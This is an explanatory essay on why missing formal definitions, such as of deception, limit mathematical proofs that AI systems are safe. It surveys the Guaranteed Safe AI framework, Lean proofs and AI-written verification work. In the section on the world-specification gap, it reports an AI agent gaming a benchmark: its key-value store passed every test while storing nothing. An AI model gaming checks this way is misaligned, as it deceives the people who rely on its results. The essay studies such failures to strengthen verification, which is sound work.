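# Missing formal definitions as a limit on proving AI systems safe

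## What a formal guarantee about an AI system consists of

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system has an exactly stated property in an exactly described setting. The practice, called formal verification, comes from computer science, where engineers have used it to prove properties of chips and programs since the 1980s. It is appealing because a proof covers every case the setting allows, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. Some AI safety researchers want the same assurance for AI systems. Two statements they might want to prove illustrate what that would take: "the controller never runs the motor in both directions at once" and "the assistant never deceives its user".

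The sentence about the motor is easy to state formally. A motor controller has one output that drives the motor forward and another that drives it in reverse. If the true-or-false variables `forward` and `reverse` represent these outputs, the sentence means that they are never both true. Any two engineers will interpret this statement the same way.

The sentence about the assistant is harder to formalize, although it has the same grammar. Formalizing it requires deciding what the assistant believes, if it believes anything, and whether a true but misleading answer counts as deception. It also requires deciding whether the assistant must intend the user's false belief or whether it is enough that the user ends up with one, and whether the assistant deceives the user if it notices an error and leaves it alone. Several formal accounts of deception exist, and they answer such questions differently.

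### Specifications, provers and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. It can leave most of the system's behaviour open. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of the software verification company Galois, gives the example of the borrow checker in the programming language Rust, which enforces one short rule, that the program will not cause memory errors. A program that passes may be useless or badly designed, but it will not fail in that way. Dodds also lists five properties of a useful specification. It is mathematically clean, it is easy to reason about, it has a clear boundary between the inside and the outside of the system, designers and users broadly agree on it, and it stays much the same when the system changes. The motor rule has all five. A rule against deception would have difficulty meeting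 even the boundary requirement, because deception takes place partly in the user's mind, outside the system.

Engineers and mathematicians write specifications in a proof assistant, a language and tool for definitions and proofs that a machine can confirm. Lean and Rocq are two of the best known. In a Lean simplified for reading, the motor rule takes three lines:

```
structure Outputs := (forward : Bool) (reverse : Bool)
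def Safe (o : Outputs) := not (o.forward and o.reverse)
theorem never_both : for every input i, Safe (controller i)
```

The top line defines an output as a pair of true-or-false values. The middle line calls an output `Safe` if the two values are not both true. The last line is the claim that needs a proof, where `controller` is the control program, which has its own definition in the same language. Suppose the program reads two buttons, and switches `forward` on when only the forward button is down and `reverse` on when only the reverse button is down. None of the four possible button combinations switches both outputs on, and checking each one is a complete proof. With 64 buttons there would be about 18 billion billion combinations, so a proof would have to cover many of them at once.

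Someone could write the other rule in the same style, as `not (Deceives assistant user c)` for every conversation `c`. Lean would report an error at `Deceives` because the word has no definition.

A prover, which may be a conventional program or an AI system, searches for a proof. A proof checker, a small program, tests whether each step of a finished proof follows from the rules of logic and what came before. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. An alphabet of 50 symbols yields around 10^170 strings of 100 symbols. Real provers search far more efficiently than by trying every string, but they still have to find a proof among these candidates, whereas a checker reads one string once. The paper gives the example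 of a checker for the proof system Metamath, which is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

One example of the scale is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture was open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the exported proof, a file of some 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.

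This asymmetry is why proof attracts people who worry about AI systems they cannot trust. A checker works the same way whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or a hostile machine. Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". The argument requires a sound checker, and soundness became a practical concern in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel (the small component that every Lean proof must pass) and in other checkers. The usual protection is to run several independent checkers, on the theory that they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, the one that needed only 3 minutes 15 seconds, and formally proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

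None of this shows whether the theorem was worth proving. If someone supplies the deception rule's missing definition with one under which nothing counts as deceiving, the theorem has a one-line proof that every checker accepts. Mathematicians know this danger. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release. They treated it as three separate questions whether the statement was correct, whether the proof was valid, and whether the theorem in Alpöge's library was the same as that statement. Software settled the last two. For the first, they relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement.

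### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The motor theorem concerns the outputs of a program. Most of what people fear from AI is the effect of outputs on machines, markets or users, so a guarantee against it needs a mathematical description of those surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) builds on this idea and gives a family of approaches a common name and structure. Dalrymple had already explained the motive in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), a planning document for the British research funder ARIA, arguing that AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience and that testing will not be reliable enough to certify them. The 2024 framework has three parts.

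| Part | Takes in | Gives out | In the motor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The system's actions and the state of its surroundings | The possible consequences, often with probabilities | How switches and motor respond to the two outputs |
| Safety specification | A course of events | Whether that course is acceptable | Power never flows in both directions at once |
| Verifier | The AI system, the world model and the specification | A proof certificate that others can audit, if it finds one | A proof that no sequence of button presses breaks the rule |

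The guarantee is a quantity. Write π for the AI system, M for the world model and S for the set of acceptable courses of events. The verifier then tries to establish that

P_M(the course of events is in S, given π) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest risk that people are willing to accept. When ε is zero and M leaves no possible course out, the rule holds without exception. The subscript matters more than it looks, because the probability is a probability according to M. Change the model and the same system may get a different number, or no guarantee at all. For the assistant, M would have to contain the user: what they know, how they read an answer and what they come to believe afterwards.

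Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of the guarantee in levels, roughly by how much safety an option would provide if it worked. At the lowest level for world models, there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret, followed by a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. Above these are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics. At the top level, the guarantee needs no world model because it holds in every possible world.

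Specifications also fall on a scale, which starts with having no specification at all. At the lower levels, the standard of safety is implicit in human judgements or in a model trained to imitate them. Higher levels state the standard explicitly, so people can inspect it. The highest level is a specification that covers everything people might want in any context, which nobody is close to writing. Verifiers have a scale too, from ordinary testing to complete proof. A project can rank high on one scale and low on another. For example, it might have a complete proof that relies on a simulator people can't read, in which case the proof only establishes results about the simulator.

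Critics have focused on that dependence. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the framework, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and the effort might be better spent on studying threats directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, and the world seldom comes in that form. The framework does move the difficulty into the world model, but this has some value because outsiders can find and challenge the assumptions in an explicit model.

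Engineers already deal with a modest version of this problem. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. The engineers write an executable model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then check whether the model and the production code give the same results on the same inputs. The proof covers only the model, and the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

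### What a formal vocabulary adds

The three lines about the motor depend on almost no other definitions. More ambitious specifications need a formal vocabulary, which is a shared library of machine-readable definitions, with basic facts proved about them, that many people can use to write specifications. In Lean, for example, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line, which means that wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from a known list of exceptions, the real part of the input is one half. The line is short because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already defines the zeta function, using definitions of complex numbers, limits and much else. One of Sutherland's files contains only the statements of this and four related theorems, together with the Mathlib material they depend on, and it has 51,692 declarations.

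Most of that work predates the proof, and people did it for other reasons as well. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that defined the zeta function and related functions in Mathlib, stated the Riemann hypothesis using those definitions, and used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in arithmetic progressions. Proofs of known results save later researchers work. They also test the definitions, since a faulty definition of the zeta function would probably have made some familiar theorem about it unprovable. When Alpöge's library appeared, people already agreed on what it was supposed to prove.

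A vocabulary for the assistant would work the same way. `Deceives` might draw on `Believes`, `Asserts` and `Causes`, and a definition of manipulation could reuse `Believes`. Somebody would prove simple facts about each term, for instance that an assistant does not deceive a user whose beliefs it leaves unchanged. A reader who thinks deception includes keeping a person in an existing error would reject that result and see immediately that the definition differs from their own.

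Differences between definitions can go unnoticed in ordinary prose. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up research priorities for AI safety in *The Singapore Consensus*, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They found that different authors used "a variety of non-equivalent definitions". Their glossary therefore defines terms only as they use them, and they don't claim that its definitions are better than the alternatives. A formal library could contain two definitions of deception, but each would need its own name, and nobody could apply a theorem about one to the other without a proof connecting them.

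### The world-specification gap

In the motor example, each output might drive a relay, a switch that takes 20 milliseconds to open again. If an operator releases the forward button and immediately presses reverse, both relays are closed for 20 milliseconds, even though the two outputs are never true together. The theorem holds and its proof is correct, but its setting treated relays as instantaneous. Even if the relays were perfect, the owner might also have wanted the motor never to go from full speed forward straight into reverse, because that strips the gears, but nobody wrote that requirement down.

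Both failures belong to the world-specification gap, which has two sides. The requirements in a written specification can differ from what the people concerned want, and its world model can differ from the real environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the first difference the requirement gap and the second the model gap. In its main example, an AI agent was told to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test, but its program stored nothing. The agent had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so it regenerated them on demand. The requirements did not state that a store must keep what its clients give it, and the test environment lacked the arbitrary values that real clients supply. More realistic test data would have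 narrowed the model gap, but the specification would still have lacked the requirement to store clients' data.

On this account, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap, in which a system violates its stated requirements within the assumed environment and the tests fail to catch it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and environments change after the proof is done. The practical aim is then to keep narrowing both gaps with evidence from use.

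Terms in this area vary. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) uses "world-spec gap" more narrowly, for dangers such as side-channel attacks, in which an intruder learns a secret from a physical trace such as how long a computation takes. It treats finding out what people want, and checking that a specification captures it, as a separate problem. Song and colleagues adopt two older terms from systems engineering. Verification means checking whether the system was built correctly, and validation means checking whether it was the right system to build.

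The gap between a requirement and its formal specification can sometimes be closed completely. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the case of a requirement that is formal from the start, such as an official data schema. The specification can then be the requirement itself, or engineers can prove the two equivalent. For requirements in natural language, the paper leaves final acceptance to authorised human judgement, "since no computation can decide it". The rule about deception is a requirement of this kind, and so was the rule about the motor, which began as an English sentence. Judging that two variables capture the motor rule takes a few seconds, but that judgement still missed the gears.

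## Whether proofs or definitions are the scarce part

The argument for putting definitions ahead of provers has four premises.

1. A guarantee is no stronger than its weakest part.
2. Proofs have become cheap.
3. The definitions that safety claims need do not exist.
4. They are missing because nobody has done the shared work of writing them, and that work is possible.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect a formal vocabulary for safety to do more for provably safe AI than another improvement in provers. Much depends on the last premise, because if nobody can write a coherent definition of deception, money spent on a library of such definitions is wasted, however easy proofs become.

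### What makes a part the bottleneck

The bottleneck of a guarantee is the part whose improvement would add the most assurance. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a flaw at one in a million for the proof, 10% for the world model and 20% for the specification. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three parts are sound is

0.999999 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.72

A flawless proof would leave this figure at 0.72, while halving the chance of a flawed specification would raise it to 0.81. If any flaw ruins the guarantee, the premise about the weakest part follows from arithmetic, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. These numbers are invented. In practice, engineers have some basis for estimating the number for the proof, because they can run several independent proof checkers, but very little basis for estimating the other two.

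Many flaws do less damage than that. The motor theorem still rules out simultaneous outputs, even though the rule's author forgot about the gears. An omission that would invalidate a broad claim may not affect a narrow one. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". Anyone can check a bug report, which claims only that some failure exists. But a mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the checking software can invalidate a proof's claim that no failure exists anywhere in its setting.

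### What proofs cost now

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had long agreed on this statement when, in 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude turned the 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. It maintains a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next.

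Software offers a closer comparison with AI systems, and the largest result so far dates from October 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, the short pieces of code that pass an input to a library.

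Every entry point got the same kind of theorem, which a simplified notation can express in one line:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(program, x) exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a program must finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to be true) to exit normally. The no-crash theorem covers every possible input, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million, while a fuzzer tests only a sample.

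The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to invent them. The project left Claude to find the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the same total, while Keles writes of a billion lines. If each of the 239 entry points has its own program, 600,000 lines per program makes 143 million, so the smaller total is much more plausible.

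The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. In a separate exercise, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. This is a stronger result, because a decompression routine could satisfy the no-crash theorem even if its output were always wrong.

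The guarantees apply only to the 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions. They don't cover programs that use the same libraries in another way or on another kind of processor. The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program, including its built-in copy of the standard C library. Zellic, a security firm that sells services in this area, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Zellic's engineers combined AI models with expert human guidance, so the work was not fully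 automatic.

### Studies in which models fail to find proofs

Other evidence suggests that provers still fail at small tasks. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, want tests of AI coding ability to require proofs, because passing tests gives weak evidence about rare bugs. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that k random tests all miss it is

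(1 − ε)^k

A thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 10,000. Java's standard binary search had such a bug for nearly a decade. The search added two positions in a list before halving the sum, and for very large lists the sum was too big for the computer's number format. None of the tests used a list that large.

Amrollahi and colleagues then measured how often models could prove their own code correct. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 specifications from two sets of Lean tasks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153). Each model wrote a program for every task. If the program compiled and passed its tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification, then 50 to prove that it didn't.

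| Outcome | Verina, Claude | Verina, GPT | VeriBench, Claude | VeriBench, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Did not compile | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

Neither model proved any of its programs wrong. The programs without a verdict may well be correct, since the tasks are simple, but the models could not prove it. The benchmarks supplied the specifications, so proofs were the scarce part in this experiment.

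However, the experiment used fixed prompt templates and limited each call's output to 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran the same Claude model as an agent that could search Mathlib, read Lean's error messages and revise its work. They also ran agents on GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They tested the agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. Where the benchmark's own specification was sound, the agents wrote a program and proved it correct in 67.9% to 92.3% of cases, with Claude and GPT-5.4 near the top of the range.

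The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ. But CLEVER and about a third of VeriBench derive from the same older collection of problems, HumanEval, and the gap between 0.7% and roughly 90% is so large that task differences alone probably don't explain it. Time and tools probably account for much of it. Results on CLEVER itself show a similar jump. In the first tests, the best systems solved one of its 161 problems from start to finish. The best of the three agents solved 59 under the same scoring, and Sosso and colleagues found that faulty scoring was the main reason it didn't score higher.

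Proofs have become easy to produce for the kinds of program that people have tried, given a capable agent and enough computing time. A single model with little computing time still often fails.

### Why specifications are hard to score

CLEVER also tests specification writing. An agent reads an English description of a function and writes a specification in Lean. To score a point, it must then prove that its specification accepts exactly the same behaviour as one written by a human expert. Over three runs, Claude wrote specifications that counted as reasonable readings of the English for 159 of the 161 problems, but the scoring accepted 67.

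In its first run, Claude matched the expert's specification in 59 of 161 cases. It reported an error in the expert's version in 66 cases, in its own version in 9, and in both in one. In another 22, it judged the two specifications to be different but defensible readings, and the remaining 4 attempts ran out of time. Proving equivalence was rarely the obstacle. After all the runs, Sosso and colleagues listed 80 of the 161 expert specifications as faulty. They sent their findings to CLEVER's creators, who reviewed and accepted all of them.

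Ambiguity causes trouble even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a function that should "return the second-largest number in a list" returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3 if equal numbers count separately, and 3 if only distinct values count. Each reading has a clean specification that a program can satisfy, but the two aren't equivalent, so no proof can show that they are, and a scorer with one reference answer has to fail one of them. Sosso and colleagues tried to get round this by asking Claude for all the admissible readings of the 105 problems still without a match. Claude produced 290 specifications, of which 15 matched, covering 11 problems.

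Two specifications can also be proved equivalent when both are nonsense. One might require a number that is both above and below zero, and the other a number equal to itself plus one. No program can satisfy either, so both accept no behaviour at all, which makes them equivalent.

On these figures, writing specifications is no harder for an AI agent than proving programs correct, with success rates of 98.8% and at most 92.3% respectively. But the two rates were measured differently. Lean checked the proofs, while the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected Claude's work for evident errors. There was no formal standard to check the specifications against, and the human-written ones had turned out to be wrong half the time. The functions were also short and dealt with lists, numbers and strings, for which Lean already has every term. If experts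 get half of such specifications wrong, a rule about deception will need much more checking, because even its basic terms have not been formally defined.

### Systems with nothing to verify against

The most direct defence of the premise that missing definitions are the limit is Dodds's essay for Galois. In the essay's story, aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless people deliver a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thinks people could do it if they spent enough, because they have already built a verified compiler, CompCert. Then different aliens demand a verified web browser, and people fail because nobody can say formally what a web browser is. Dodds's hypothesis is that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive".

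The field's successes fit this hypothesis. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) all have jobs that mathematics describes well. For most other systems, developers have informal specifications, such as manuals, slide decks and stories about what users want to do. In an old system, the program itself may serve as the specification, so any change counts as an error. Keles makes a similar distinction by comparing software to cars. A database has precise requirements, as an engine does, while a user interface is more like a car seat, which has guidelines, customers' demands and questions of taste. An AI assistant is also like the seat, because it deals directly with users.

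A system can have provable properties without a complete specification. The libraries in Anthropic's project had no formal account of everything they should do, but "exits normally" was clear enough for all of them. A safety guarantee may likewise need only a few properties of a system. The premise that missing definitions limit safety proofs therefore has to be about particular terms, such as "deceive", which has no agreed formal meaning for an assistant as "crash" does for a compiled program.

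Engineers who use AI provers increasingly describe specification as the harder part. In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* expected AI to make verification much cheaper, because a language model can keep trying until a proof checker accepts its proof. The challenge would then be defining the right specification, although Kleppmann thought this much easier than writing proofs by hand had been. By September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus reported in *The proof is in the spec* that this shift had happened. They discuss how Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had Claude formalize a software kit from a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this good news but add that such a run finds bugs without settling whether the code is correct. They write that the bottleneck is now "specification, modeling, and choosing the right abstractions", along with assumptions and formalisms.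 Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise and so benefits if customers agree.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the company's attempt to formalize the mathematics behind its cryptography. Claude could generate proofs with little human involvement, but writing the trusted base, the definitions and statements that the proofs rely on, was harder. People reviewed the theorems by comparing the English and Lean versions side by side. The exercise caught an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The company had claimed that one protocol leaked no information, but it was only "statistically" zero-knowledge, meaning that it might leak a negligible amount.

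Making proofs easier to produce also removes a safeguard. When a verification project took years, readers could assume that its authors had not spent them on a trivial property, because their reputations depended on the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and for most of it nobody's reputation is at stake in the same way. Even the older, carefully reviewed projects had bugs.

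Where easily produced proofs have worked best, the specification came from another source. The library project took it from fuzz tests, and the zlib proof took it from a published standard. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating Rocq code into Lean that takes the specification from the original program, generating a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes software that converts production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean. Two shared libraries of formal cryptography, ArkLib and CompPoly, supply the mathematical statements that the code should satisfy, and two AI provers look for the proofs.

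No published standard defines deception precisely enough to prove that an assistant never deceives its user, and there is no older assistant, known to be honest, whose behaviour a new one could copy. The libraries that Klaus and colleagues used are the nearest thing to a model for the missing vocabulary, but they come from a field that has worked with precise definitions for decades.

### Obstacles other than missing definitions

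Large neural networks are hard to verify even for properties that everyone can state. The standard example is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer the same. For an image classifier f, an image x and a tolerance δ, the property is

for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most δ, f(x′) = f(x)

The definition takes one line, and all the difficulty is in the proof. A common type of unit in these networks, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and n units can have up to 2^n combinations of modes. For 300 units, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools calculate a range for each unit's output instead of checking every combination, but ranges lose information. Suppose two units always produce the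 same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates that it could be anything from −1 to 1. The error can grow with each layer. Researchers have compared such tools since 2020 in an annual contest called VNN-COMP, on networks far smaller than the ones behind today's assistants.

For this property, then, the proof is the bottleneck. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving nothing about the network. Suppose that a neural network decides how to drive the motor and proposes two values, `f` and `r`. A last step turns them into the real outputs:

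```
forward := f and not r
reverse := r and not f
```

The outputs are never both true, whatever the network proposes, and a proof only has to consider the four combinations of `f` and `r`, regardless of the network's size. But the last step works because a program can evaluate the motor rule. A similar guard for an assistant would have to decide whether a draft answer deceives the user, which requires the missing definition. If that definition refers to what the assistant believes, it may also be necessary to prove properties of the network's internals, and then both proofs and definitions are scarce.

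A more general obstacle is that no fixed set of proof rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. Take any program P that has no access to the motor, and build a second program that runs P and, if P ever finishes, switches on both outputs. The second program obeys the motor rule exactly when P runs forever. Suppose some set of proof rules could certify every safe program and never certified an unsafe one. A computer could then find out whether any given P finishes by running P while searching through all possible proofs that the second program is safe. Eventually, either P would finish or the search would find a proof. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine whether every given program finishes, so such a set of rules can't exist.

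Amrollahi and colleagues accept this limit and still favour proofs, because a checker only has to confirm the proofs it receives. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe systems argues similarly that people should design systems "so that their safety can be formally verified". For example, a programmer who wants to guarantee that a loop ends can build it around a whole number that falls at every step and can't go below zero. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that this loop ends. This approach works well for ordinary software but is less convincing for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody designs it line by line to make a proof possible.

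Weak demand could also explain why there are so few guarantees. Compilers and microkernels have good specifications, and people know how to verify them, yet Dodds observes that almost none of the ones in everyday use have a proof, because the benefit has not justified the effort. Definitions of harm or deception might likewise go mostly unused. However, verification becomes more worthwhile as proofs get easier to produce and threats to software grow. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. Kleppmann adds that AI-written code also creates demand, since a proof could replace human review. Keles reports a steep rise in verification startups. All three describe demand for secure and correct software, though, and a company can want that without wanting a proof that its assistant doesn't mislead people.

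Zac Hatfield-Dodds's case that formal verification is overrated goes further. Hatfield-Dodds could agree that definitions are the weakest part of a guarantee and still advise against working on them, because studying threats directly might make people safer for the same effort. Calling definitions the bottleneck only compares them with the other parts of a guarantee. Whether a guarantee is preferable to other ways of reducing risk depends on how much it would cover once finished and how well its world model matches the world.

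The difficulty of proving claims about neural networks weakens the premise that proofs are easy to produce, at least for claims about what happens inside a model. Turing's theorem barely weakens that premise for systems that people design with a proof in mind. Weak demand for formal definitions would explain why they are missing, but it would not show that they are impossible to write.

Dodds disagrees with the argument about whether formal definitions are possible. He thinks there is reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification can be written for most systems, and that a well-funded effort would first have to invent a lot of new computer science. ArkLib and CompPoly show that people can build and share formal definitions when a field's concepts are already precise. Nobody knows yet whether deception can be specified precisely, like a cryptographic protocol, or resists specification,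 as a web browser seems to, and the answer may be different for other terms such as harm.

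## How people check that a formal statement says what they meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. In simplified notation, it is:

```
FermatsLastTheorem :=
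  for all natural numbers a, b, c and n,
  if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean compiles the original without an error, but the statement is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Anybody who tried to prove this version would fail, and would probably find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof can succeed without exposing the mistake. If the author had typed `n < 0` instead of `n ≥ 3`, the condition would never hold, since no natural number is below 0. The statement would then be trivial to prove, like a deception rule under which nothing counts as deceiving. People need other methods to find statements that are too weak.

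### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the extended function equals zero. Mathlib's one-line statement has five clauses:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s |
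| `riemannZeta s = 0` | at which the zeta function is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | leaving out −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and leaving out 1, where the function has no value, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is one half. |

The clauses take a minute to read, but the name `riemannZeta` stands for a long construction. Loeffler and Stoll could not use the sum as their definition, because it only works when the real part of s is above 1. They started from an integral, subtracted the fractions 1/s and 1/(1 − s), and multiplied the result by another factor. Few readers could tell by looking that this gives the zeta function, so Loeffler and Stoll proved facts that any number theorist would expect of it:

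- ζ(2) = π²/6.
- When the real part of s is above 1, ζ(s) is the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. This is the Euler product.
- A formula called the functional equation relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s).

Each fact could have been false if the definition were wrong. If the construction had accidentally left out the leading 1 of the sum, ζ(2) would be about 0.645 instead of 1.645, and nobody could have proved the formula for it. The Euler product is a much stronger check, because it determines the function wherever the real part of s is above 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, there is only one way to extend the function from there to all other complex numbers except s = 1 so that it stays differentiable. Loeffler and Stoll proved that their function is such an extension, so it can differ from the textbook function only at s = 1.

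The one oversight in their work was a missing `s ≠ 1` clause when Loeffler first announced the formal Riemann hypothesis. A function in Lean must have a value for every input, and by convention 1/0 is 0, so the fraction 1/(1 − s) gives Mathlib's zeta function a meaningless "junk value" at 1. Two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that if this value happened to be 0, the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. A delicate calculation showed that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ ≈ 0.577. This is about −0.98 rather than 0, so the original statement was correct, though only by luck.

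Another way to find out what a statement means is to delete a clause and see what changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the statements in Alpöge's proof, does this one clause at a time. Without the clause about trivial zeros, s = −2 is a counterexample. Deleting `s ≠ 1` leaves an equivalent statement, and Lean has checked a proof of the equivalence.

People can also compare a definition with an independent one. Loeffler and Stoll mention an earlier Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis by Gomes and Kontorovich, which uses the alternating sum η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − … This sum equals (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s), and the extra factor has zeros where the real part of s is 1. Working with η can lead to different mistakes from working with ζ, so a proof that the two versions are equivalent would be good evidence that both are correct, but Loeffler and Stoll did not attempt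 one.

All this testing relied on facts about the zeta function that mathematicians have agreed on since the nineteenth century or earlier. To test a definition of harm in the same way, someone would first need facts about harm that nearly everyone accepts.

### How the Lean community certified the proof

Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026. Eight days earlier, Xena had set out questions to ask before believing any claim that Lean has checked a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as the four criteria for their certification:

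1. The formal statement matches the informal one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Because experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition, nobody had to read Alpöge's library to settle the match with the informal statement.

Compiling turns the source code into the low-level proof that checkers read. Dozens of people compiled the library, and all got the same exported proof file. Compiling can be a serious obstacle with AI-written proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also ran the code in an isolated environment, because Lean code can delete files while it compiles.

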